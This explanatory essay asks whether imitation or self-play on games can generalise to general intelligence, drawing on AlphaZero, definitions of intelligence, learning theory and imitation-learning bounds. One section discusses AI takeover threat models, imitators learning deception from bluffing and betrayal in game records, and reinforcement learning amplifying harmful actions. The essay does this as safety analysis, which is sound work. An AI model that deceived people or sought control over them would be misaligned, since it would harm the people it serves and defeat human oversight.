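# Can behaviour learned from games and other narrow domains generalise to general intelligence, and how varied must the training data be?

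## Background: learning from examples, kinds of generalisation, and general intelligence

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, not from rules written by a programmer. Games have long been a popular source of this data because they have fixed rules and clear results, and chess and Go also have large archives of human play. Programs that learned from games now play both better than any person. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of learning can lead to general intelligence, roughly competence across the whole range of tasks that people handle. Some hold that it cannot, because a record of people playing a game contains only the small part of human behaviour that the game requires (the narrow-data argument). Others hold that general competence can emerge from training on sufficiently varied data (the varied-data view), which leaves open how varied the data must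 be.

It helps to distinguish what the data contain, what a learner acquires from them, and what the learner already had.

### Imitation, reward and self-play

The most direct way to learn a game from people is to copy their moves, which researchers call imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a function to recorded examples. In the standard account, given in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), the data are pairs (s, a), where s is a state of the world and a is the action the expert took in it. The learner is a policy, π(a|s), which takes a state and returns a probability for each available action. In practice the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each recorded pair, the loss is −ln π(a|s), which is close to zero when the policy gives the expert's move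 a probability close to one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over all the pairs.

Suppose an archive holds a thousand chess games that reached the position after 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6, in which both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares and brought out a knight. White then played bishop to b5 in 500 of them, bishop to c4 in 300, and other moves in the rest. A policy that gives bishop to b5 a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on each of the 500 games, compared with 0.69 if it gives the move a probability of 0.5. The average loss over the thousand games is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the archive. The calculation doesn't use who won or what White was thinking. And since the policy can only output chess moves, it can't represent anything else the players could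 do.

The archive also fixes the training distribution, meaning which situations a learner meets in training and how often. Strong players seldom give away a queen on the fifth move, so the archive has few of the positions that follow. A policy that copies strong players will still make errors, and an error can lead to a position for which it has few examples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, describes the same problem when a slightly misaligned grasp leads to states that no demonstration covered. The survey does not present this as a flaw in imitation itself. Learning from human demonstrations has solved some tasks on which competing reward-based methods failed, and much depends on which situations the demonstrations cover.

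Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without an expert's moves. The model acts in an environment, a world with its own rules, observations, actions and rewards, such as one game. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the model, often an earlier one. Human skill no longer limits the model, and it can play as many games as the computing budget allows. But more games do not add new environments, so a model rewarded only for winning at Go still sees only Go positions.

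### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo used both methods, training its networks first on games between human experts and then by self-play (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). According to the lecture notes *AlphaGo*, the first stage used about 160,000 games by strong amateurs and professionals, which yielded some 29 million pairs of position and move. The resulting policy predicted the human move 57% of the time and, by itself, played like a strong amateur. In the second stage it played against older versions of itself, and after each game the training made all the winner's moves slightly more probable and all the loser's moves slightly less so. Another network learned to estimate the likely winner from a position. During a match, a search procedure combined these networks to look many moves ahead. In March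 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero extended the method to other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it started from random parameters and was given only the rules of each game. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish. During training, AlphaZero also found all twelve of the openings most popular among human players, so some of the information in human game records is about chess itself, and a learner can recover it from the rules without seeing any human games.

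Both programs could only play board games, and AlphaGo played only Go. AlphaZero's training procedure was more general, but it produced a separate network for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and each network started training from random numbers. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play* that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, and that the engineers had to design the input and output layers by hand for each game. A network whose inputs are chessboards and whose outputs are chess moves cannot even receive a question in arithmetic.

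### Where training starts

AlphaZero learned from scratch, starting with random parameters. Present-day language models have already been through pretraining when they encounter a game. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of mostly human text. After pretraining, developers adjust the model in post-training, either by having it imitate selected examples or by reinforcement learning.

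Pretraining has the same form as imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually wrote. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) even treats next-token prediction as a game, one that leads a long way towards general capabilities but that a developer can play only once with a given dataset. A network that copies chess moves and a language model in pretraining therefore minimise the same kind of quantity. Apart from size and design, they differ in how much of human behaviour their training data covers. Because of this difference, the interpretation of a game-training experiment depends on whether the model started from scratch or was already pretrained. If a pretrained model gets better at algebra after training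 on Tetris, the algebra may well have come from the text.

### A ladder of generalisation

The word "generalise" covers achievements of very different sizes. For a model that has trained on one or more games, one can rank them by how far the test lies from the training:

1. New positions. A chess policy finds a good move in a middlegame that occurs in none of its training games. Every competent chess network does this, since most games leave the known record fairly early.
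2. New levels. A model that has practised on some levels of CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a generating program, completes levels it has never met.
3. New games. A model that has learned several video games has to cope with one that has different rules, as in the GVGAI competition, which tests entrants on games they have not seen.
4. Non-game tasks. A model that has trained on a game gets better at, say, mathematics problems.

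Performing well on new positions and levels is within-domain generalisation, and improving on non-game tasks is cross-domain transfer. New games fall between the two, and their exact place depends on the game. As an exercise, Plaat asks readers to test whether training on a 4×4 Othello board speeds up learning on 6×6 and 8×8 boards. Few people would call Othello on a larger board a new game, but Go is clearly a new game for a system trained on chess.

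In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) classes success on unseen CoinRun levels as only "local" generalisation, because the levels are new samples from a known distribution. He reserves "broad" generalisation for systems that handle a whole category of tasks, including situations their designers did not foresee, and "extreme" generalisation for entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Even local generalisation can be limited. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably.

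Chollet also points out that a task can be new to a program but familiar to its developers, who may have built in the answer. His stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires the program to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

How far up the ladder a system must climb to count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared a large number of definitions, mostly from psychologists, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

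Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in the set E

π is the agent, which is still a rule that gives probabilities for the next action, but it can now use the whole history of the interaction. The set E contains every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest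 hypothesis that fits the evidence. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. V is very high for chess and low for other environments, since the machine only plays chess. Chess alone can add at most 2^(−K(chess)) to the sum. If the rules of chess fitted into 1,000 bits, which is surely too few, that would be about 10^(−301). A crude learner, which only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many simple environments. The same arithmetic applies to a trained AlphaZero chess network, no matter how much better it plays than Deep Blue.

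The formula has problems as a measure of intelligence. K is not computable, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to use an approximation to build a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter themselves acknowledge that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score especially well.

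Chollet takes that last point as a reason to give up the universal scale and to measure intelligence over a stated scope of tasks, in practice the tasks that people care about. His main objection, though, is to measuring skill at all. Developers can buy skill at any known task, either with built-in knowledge or with more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience:

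I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ], with the sum running over curricula C

For each task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value one places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. P is priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training. E is experience, the relevant new information that the system received during training. GD is generalisation difficulty, the fraction of an adequate solution that is missing from the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, combined. If the training already contains everything needed for the test, GD is zero and so is the score.

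Deep Blue does badly by this measure because its makers supplied its chess knowledge, so P is large and almost nothing remains to generalise to. AlphaZero had far less built in and relied instead on experience, with 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. Over a scope of human tasks, both score zero on almost every item. Chollet assesses the intelligence of the learning process, not of the finished chess network, which he calls a "skill program", an output of that process. He argues that people draw the wrong inference from chess because a human who plays well must have used general abilities to learn the game, whereas a machine can get there by a shortcut.

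This definition also has critics. Chollet built a benchmark for it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles on coloured grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such a test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence that training on games improves general intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the training helps if the model then collects more reward across other environments, no matter how much data the improvement took. Chollet's definition requires the model to learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, and it discounts the model's score for any relevant knowledge the model already had. Broad pretraining can therefore raise a model's score on Legg and Hutter's measure while doing little to raise it on Chollet's.

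## The argument that a game contains only a small part of human behaviour, and the replies

The narrow-data argument is about a system that learns from scratch by copying people's moves in one game. It has four steps:

1. Training adjusts an imitator only so that it matches the recorded actions in the recorded situations.
2. The situations in a game call on few human abilities.
3. Training therefore puts no pressure on the imitator to acquire abilities that the records never require.
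4. So the imitator acquires only the part of human behaviour that the game calls for, which falls far short of general intelligence.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the debate that followed his post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Another participant had observed that reinforcement learners reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did. Cohen replied that other players are unusually easy to model in games, and that people's behaviour in a game is a "vanishingly small fraction" of what an AI would need to know about them to take over the world.

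### How well the steps hold up

The claim about what training adjusts follows from the loss function, which depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to recorded moves in recorded positions. But many different networks can reach the same loss, some by storing patterns and others by looking ahead, and they may behave differently outside the recorded games.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that if a flexible model that prefers simple explanations learns to imitate human decisions, it should approximate the process behind them. That process includes planning, so an archive of chess games might teach something more general than chess moves. But planning requires a goal, a set of available actions and an account of how the actions affect the world, as Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They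 were writing about AI takeover, but the point also applies to chess. A network that has learned to look ahead in chess does so with checkmate as the goal, chess moves as the actions and the rules of chess as its world, and nothing in the archive trains it to plan with anything else.

Some games call on more abilities than others. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, players negotiate privately before each turn, so an archive that includes their messages contains persuasion, promises and guesses about what other people believe. Even chess moves contain some information about the rest of a player's life, because people play differently when they are tired or upset.

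Such traces are usually too faint to matter much in training. Suppose that in some position rested players choose one of two moves 50% of the time and tired players choose it 51% of the time. If a network predicts 50% for everyone, its average loss on the tired players is only about 0.0002 above the minimum. By comparison, raising the probability of a move from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 1.61 each time a player makes that move. In the 2019 debate, a participant worried that an imitator would waste effort on human quirks, such as an image that sets off a childhood memory and sways a decision. Cohen instead expected that an imitator was more likely to be wrong about the quirks than about whatever matters for the task.

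The argument is weakest where it infers that a network will not acquire an ability because training puts no pressure on it to do so. A network can acquire an ability as a by-product of learning something else. If the simplest way to evaluate chess positions involved a general method for comparing quantities, chess training would produce that method, even though nothing in the chess data requires it to work outside chess. The argument therefore also has to assume that networks learn little beyond what reduces their loss, and only experiments can establish that.

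### What a million chess games contain

A million chess games of 40 moves a side would give a model trained to imitate human players 80 million positions, each paired with the move played. It could learn the rules from these, since no bishop would ever move along a file. It could learn which openings people prefer and how strong players differ from weak ones. It could also learn typical errors, as networks such as Maia do when they predict the moves of players at a given level. If the archive includes clock times, it could learn how play deteriorates when a player has ten seconds left. It could learn from resignations which positions people consider hopeless.

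The archive contains no conversation, so the imitator could not learn how a player would explain a move to a beginner. It also could not learn why people play. A father might leave his queen where his daughter can capture it because he wants her to win, and a beginner might do the same by oversight, but the archive would record both moves identically. If the archive named the players, the imitator might learn that a strong player blunders against only one opponent and predict the next blunder, but it would still have no information about affection.

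Morality is also missing from game records. A large online archive will include games by cheats who got their moves from a chess engine. An imitator could learn to predict those moves and even to recognise the style, but nothing in the moves shows that cheating is wrong. A person who learned chess from the same archive would know this from years of experience outside chess.

### Which limits more games would remove

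The chess example involves three separate limits. Some situations are missing from the data, some abilities would hardly reduce the loss even if the network had them, and the network's inputs and outputs can represent only chess.

Adding more chess games to the training data fills in missing situations only if those situations occur in chess. If a type of position turns up once in 10,000 games, a million games contain about 100 examples and ten million contain about 1,000. A request for directions never turns up in a chess game, so no number of games would provide an example.

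More games can also make a faint signal, such as the effect of tiredness, easier to detect. A learner needs on the order of 10,000 relevant moves to distinguish 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence. However, more games do not make the effect larger, and a network with limited capacity still gains more from learning tactics. Nor do more games help with abilities that leave no trace in the moves.

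Training on more games doesn't change a network's interface, but engineers can change it by writing the games out as text and training a language model on them from scratch. With the whole alphabet available, the model can in principle output any English sentence. It will give almost all of them a negligible probability, because the data and the pressure to learn are as narrow as before. A chess network can't take an arithmetic test because its interface doesn't allow it, so this inability isn't evidence about what its internal layers have learned. Experimenters have to give the network a new interface to find that out.

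Adding different kinds of games, or data from outside games, can affect all three limits at once. Cohen's proposal relied on this. Asked whether an imitation of a person would have childhood memories, he said that it might not act much like a human on that subject if none of its training tasks involved conversation and it didn't generalise from the others. His remedy was to record tasks that involve conversation, or tasks similar enough for the predictor to generalise from them. He didn't say how similar they would need to be, and most of the disagreement about training diversity is about that question.

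### The case for varied data

When the questioner pressed him on whether an imitator would remember the memories it had made up, Cohen answered that training weeds out models that lack whatever is necessary to predict the outputs. His answer reverses the third step of the narrow-data argument, because it implies that if predicting the records requires an ability, training favours networks that have it. The varied-data view applies the same reasoning to all human writing.

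Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, went further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting all the text on the internet can require more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A writer who chooses 83 and 97 only has to multiply them to get 8,051. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factorise it to predict what follows. Similarly, scientists write down what their experiment showed, but to predict the results section of their paper well, a model has to work out how the experiment would turn out.

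When the next token is a digit in the answer to a sum, a model that can only guess among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, while one that can do the sum has a loss near zero. This creates far more pressure to learn the ability than in the example of the tired chess players, where the difference in loss was only 0.0002. Most human abilities leave only faint traces in a chess archive, but varied text includes passages that depend almost entirely on one ability, such as worked sums, legal arguments, or dialogue in which one character holds a false belief.

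Variety also makes shortcuts less useful. A network whose data contain the same fifty sums over and over can store the answers. But there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if the data contain sums of every kind, in invoices, homework and sports reports, a network of limited size does better to learn how to carry digits. The same holds for grammar, geography or the motives of fictional characters, because a mechanism that works across many documents takes up less of the network than a separate shortcut for each.

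People who doubt this often object that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that the phrase describes the training task and leaves open what the trained system does internally. It adds that people, described at the same level, are also predictors, of their next sensory input. The reply is fair, but it applies equally to a network that predicts chess moves. The difference between the two networks is their training data. The pseudonymous writer janus uses the word "simulator" for any model that learns by prediction, whether from text, pixels or game states. By the definition quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, an ideal simulator reproduces its training distribution, so one trained on chess records would produce chess games.

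The varied-data view also has a gap, because a task can reward an ability that training never produces. No model has learned to factorise 600-digit numbers from the lists of primes on the internet, and much of the fall in a model's loss on ordinary text comes from learning grammar, topic and stock phrases. Yudkowsky's argument shows that predicting text has no ceiling at human level, but it does not show that training will take a model past that level. It is compatible with the narrow-data argument, since predicting a library's text could lead a long way towards general intelligence even if copying chess moves does not.

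### Byrnes on imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that even very broad imitation can copy only what people do at a given time, not the process by which they keep learning for years. That process is usually called continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability because their parameters stay fixed once training ends.

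Byrnes's example of real learning is AlphaZero, which keeps improving as long as self-play continues to change its parameters. In a test he proposed, AlphaZero trains by self-play until it reaches a chess rating of 2,500, roughly grandmaster level. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is then trained on records of AlphaZero's play at every stage from beginner to 2,500. Finally, the transformer's parameters are frozen and it continues the sequence. Byrnes was confident that it would not reach 3,500, although AlphaZero itself would with more self-play. A player rated 3,500 should take more than 99% of the points against the 2,500-rated AlphaZero.

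He accepted that copying AlphaZero at any one stage of training is easy, but doubted that a network with fixed parameters could reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, what millions of parameter updates do to another network. An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would find the right learning algorithm, but a transformer can represent only what its layers can compute. Similarly, a language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but unable to imitate how he learns during that month in a way that extends to years of work on an unknown subject. A chess archive that follows a player from the age of ten to twenty also contains her games but not what she did between them to improve.

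Byrnes's other example is a language model trained only on text that doesn't draw on linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail at hard questions that the books don't directly answer. The concepts of linear algebra build on each other. A student can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrices, or matrices without knowing what multiplying them means. The model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many of these steps it can take in sequence. A human student's brain changes as she studies the same textbooks, and after some weeks she can understand them.

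Commenters objected that a reasoning model writes long stretches of text before it answers, and each token becomes input for the next pass, so the number of sequential steps is not limited to the number of layers. After working out something about matrices, the model could write an explanation that its early layers can use immediately, and build on that. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations suited to itself, and to detect when one has failed and try another. This might be slow and messy, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

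Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. He argued that the context window already contains good explanations of matrices, and if the model can't understand those in one pass, it won't understand its own either. The commenter replied that some string of text might still work where the textbooks fail, and that it is hard to rule this out for a system that can write and test so many strings. Nobody had run the experiment. Byrnes also cited the difficulties language models had in early 2026 with unfamiliar codebases and with inventing concepts, but such observations date quickly, and his case rests mainly on the structure of the network.

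Other replies attributed the problem to the transformer rather than to imitation. A network with a large internal state that persists from one step to the next could in principle run a learning algorithm in that state. One commenter trained a small network of this kind on 50-step records of an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. The network did imitate a learner, but a very simple one that needs to track only a few averages. Another commenter cited experiments in which transformers had imitated the training histories of reinforcement learners. Byrnes could find no case in them of a transformer discovering better strategies than the reinforcement learner had shown it, and the commenter conceded that they had misread one of the graphs.

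Developers can also let a model's parameters change during use. Byrnes had no objection to that in principle, but he would credit the improvement to the update procedure, not to imitation. He also did not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. But if general intelligence means the ability to acquire new skills, as Chollet defines it, his argument implies that broad records of skilled behaviour may not be enough to produce it, because much of the learning behind that behaviour leaves no record.

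### Human restraint as something to imitate

Whether a record covers enough of human behaviour also matters for AI safety. Cohen's 2019 post proposed putting groups of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they are shown, and training a system to act as they would. Many fast copies of the system might then help prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Cohen and Hutter later gave a general argument that such imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would accept extinction, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person. An advanced imitator will probably be a good one. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which are trained to be competent rather than to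 resemble people.

They also considered Krueger's worry that an imitator might learn to pursue a goal optimally, since this can be simpler to describe than the way a human pursues it. They replied that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that no human has ever behaved like an optimal planner who seizes the world's resources just to make sure of success, so an advanced imitator should be able to tell human behaviour from optimal planning.

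All this assumes that the training data includes examples of human restraint. A network could imitate chess players perfectly and still learn no restraint, because chess gives them no occasion to show it. The network is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board, and that protection disappears if someone connects a game-trained system to a wider set of actions.

Some games would teach the wrong lesson about honesty. Bluffing is a normal part of poker, and the rules of Diplomacy allow a player to promise an ally support and then attack that ally the same turn. The people who do this may be scrupulously honest with their families and clients, but the game records would contain many examples of their successful deception and no examples of them telling the truth outside the game when it hurt their interests. Whether a system trained to imitate them would also deceive outside the game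 is an empirical question, and fine-tuning pretrained models on a narrow subject has sometimes changed their behaviour well beyond that subject.

Broader data would supply the missing honesty, but some situations appear in no human record. One critic of Cohen and Hutter's argument pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. The historical record therefore can't show that people with that much power would hold back. A defender replied that people normally gain power gradually and few want unlimited power, and that a good imitator would reflect this. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from people with much less power.

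Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator in a new situation has to give some probability to actions a human would never take, because its data don't rule them out. This becomes dangerous when developers train the system further by reinforcement learning. They commonly penalise it for straying far from the imitator's behaviour, but if the imitator gives even a little probability to a harmful action that earns a high reward, the new training can make that action much more likely with only a small penalty. Adding data reduces the problem only slowly. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

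An imitator can instead ask a person for help when it is unsure what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model of a chess player gives bishop to b5 a probability of 0.5 and bishop to c4 0.3, a second model reverses the two, and both give a third move 0.2. The imitator plays each bishop move with probability 0.3 and the third move with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it hands the decision to the person, whose choice becomes new training data. In a toy simulation, an imitator stood in for a travel agent whose clients would leave if the restaurant recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about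 487 times per run, and no client left. But the method needs a person on call for as long as new situations keep arising, and for an imitator that knows only chess, nearly every situation outside a chess game would be new.

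## What formal results say about training data and generalisation

Learning theory supports the claim that game records alone never determine how a network trained on them behaves on other inputs. This is weaker than the narrow-data argument's conclusion that such a network will learn only what the game requires. Two networks could have the same loss on a chess archive, yet one might respond sensibly to a larger board, or to an algebra problem written as text, while the other responds at random.

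Which of the two a developer gets depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning the preferences that come from the network's design, starting parameters and training procedure. Most of the mathematics below is about how much of the result the data can determine and how much depends on this bias.

### No free lunch

If three yes-or-no features describe every situation in a problem, there are eight possible situations. If each situation has a correct answer of yes or no, there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for assigning the answers. After a learner sees the correct answers for six situations, four rules still fit, one for each possible pair of answers to the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets one right on average over the four rules, the same as tossing a coin.

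David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, proves that if all possible rules are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on situations outside its training data. Under that assumption, a large neural network is expected to do no better on those situations than a program that always answers yes.

The theorem depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million situations, and almost every possible rule is a list of a million answers with no pattern that could be used to shorten it. If real problems were like that, experience would be useless to people as well. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence instead gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones. Under that kind of weighting, a learner that prefers simple rules does better than chance on situations that were not in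 its training data.

So the theorem does not favour the narrow-data argument over the varied-data view. If the remaining tasks in the world were arbitrary, a model trained on a whole library would also do no better than chance on them. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, draw the practical lesson that test tasks can't be totally unrelated to training tasks. Other results address how closely related they must be.

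### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers, which answer yes or no for each input. A classifier trains on one domain, the source, and then faces another, the target. One example is a spam filter that learned from some users' email and now has to work for a new user. They proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

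Here h is the classifier, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source and target domains. Estimating d from samples adds a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d is based on how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of classifiers that the learner could have chosen. The divergence is therefore a measure of underdetermination, because it is large when two classifiers can agree in training but disagree in the test.

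The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single available classifier achieves. It is small when one classifier can do well in both domains. Losing chess uses the same board and pieces as ordinary chess, but a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Suppose for simplicity that every position that is good in ordinary chess is bad in losing chess, and vice versa. A classifier that sees only the position, and not which game is being played, must then be wrong about each position in one of the two games. If both games produce the same positions equally often, d is 0, but the classifier's two error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1.

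In a more ordinary case, a classifier trained on masters' games judges whether White is winning with an error rate of 5%, and is then used on beginners' games. If d is 0.4 and λ is 0.06, its error rate on the beginners' games is at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.31, which is a loose guarantee but better than guessing.

For domains that do not overlap, there may be no guarantee. Suppose the source consists of chess positions and the target of algebra problems, both written as text. If the network can represent two classifiers that agree on every chess position and disagree on every algebra problem, their rates of disagreement are 0 and 1, so d takes its maximum value of 2. Half of d is then 1, which makes the theorem's upper bound on the algebra error rate at least 1, and no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate this kind of divergence by training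 a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. It is easy to tell chess from algebra, or chess from Go, and if the classifier makes no mistakes, the estimate is 2.

But a missing guarantee does not prove that the classifier will fail. Suppose a network learns to recognise even numbers from examples below 1,000 and is tested on numbers above a million. It could learn to check the last digit, or to answer yes only if a number is even and below 1,000. Both rules are perfect in training, but the second gets every even number in the test wrong. The theorem covers every classifier the network can represent, so any guarantee it gives must also hold for the second rule, even if training would nearly always produce the first.

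A stronger assumption about the learner restores the guarantee. Suppose the network could only represent rules that depend on a number's last digit, and all ten last digits were equally common in both domains. Any two rules would then disagree equally often in both domains, so d would be 0 even though the domains share no numbers. The bound therefore depends on both the learner and the data, and nobody knows how to describe the bias of a large neural network precisely enough to calculate a useful d between a game and a school subject.

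The same theory shows how data from the new domain help. If a developer minimises a weighted average of the two error rates, with weight α on the target domain, the average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). Giving the target half the weight, rather than none, halves this limit. But a small target sample gives a noisy estimate of the target error, so the best weight depends on how much data there is from each domain. In this calculation, new data help because they come from the target domain, not because they add variety. Other assumptions are needed to explain how varied data could prepare a model for domains that are missing from the data.

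### How an imitator's mistakes compound

Even within one game, an imitator's errors can carry it into unfamiliar positions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the imitator's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT², and that in some problems the excess grows with the square of T.

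A program that learns to steer from recordings of a driver who never leaves the road might err once in 1,000 steps, so ε is 0.001. If each error affected only its own step, the program would make 0.1 errors on average in a drive of 100 steps. But if the first error takes the car off the road, where the program has no examples to follow and gets every step wrong from then on, the expected number of wrong steps is 4.9. In a drive twice as long it is 18.8, almost four times as many. The formula's limits for these two drives are 10 and 40.

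Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator first trains on the expert's recordings. Then it acts for itself, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it got into. The imitator retrains on everything collected so far, including these answers, and the cycle repeats. The dataset gradually comes to include the situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to. In their tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods on two video games, Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

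If the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide road the expert can correct a bad turn in a few steps, so u is small. With u = 3, the limit for the 100-step drive would be 0.3 instead of 10. Beside a cliff, u could be as large as T, and then the limit is no lower than before. DAgger also needs an expert who can be consulted during training, so an archive of old games is not enough.

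#### When recordings are enough

For more than a decade, many researchers took the square law to mean that learning from recordings alone was inherently inefficient. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this doesn't follow. They considered the logarithmic loss that developers actually use. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

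8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward available in one game, n is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the game does not appear in the bound. If a win earns a reward of 1 and any other result earns 0, then with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 games guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, whether the games last 40 moves or 400.

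The proof avoids the square law by looking at whole games instead of single moves. The imitator's game and the expert's are identical until the point where the imitator would first choose differently. The chance that they disagree at least once in a game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, and the imitator can reduce it by training on the expert's games. Longer games offer more chances to disagree, but each recording also contains more evidence about the expert's policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall stayed the same or fell as the task got longer.

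The newer result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose formula takes the error rate per move as given. The newer result describes how low that rate becomes for a given number of complete training games. It requires one policy, with the same parameters, to cover every step of the game. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, as some older analyses allowed, the dependence on game length returns.

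People don't always make the same move in the same position. Foster and colleagues found that when the expert acts partly at random, the imitator's shortfall shrinks more slowly as games are added, and that the number of games needed can grow with the square of their length if rewards come at every step. They proved this for any imitation method, including those that can question the expert.

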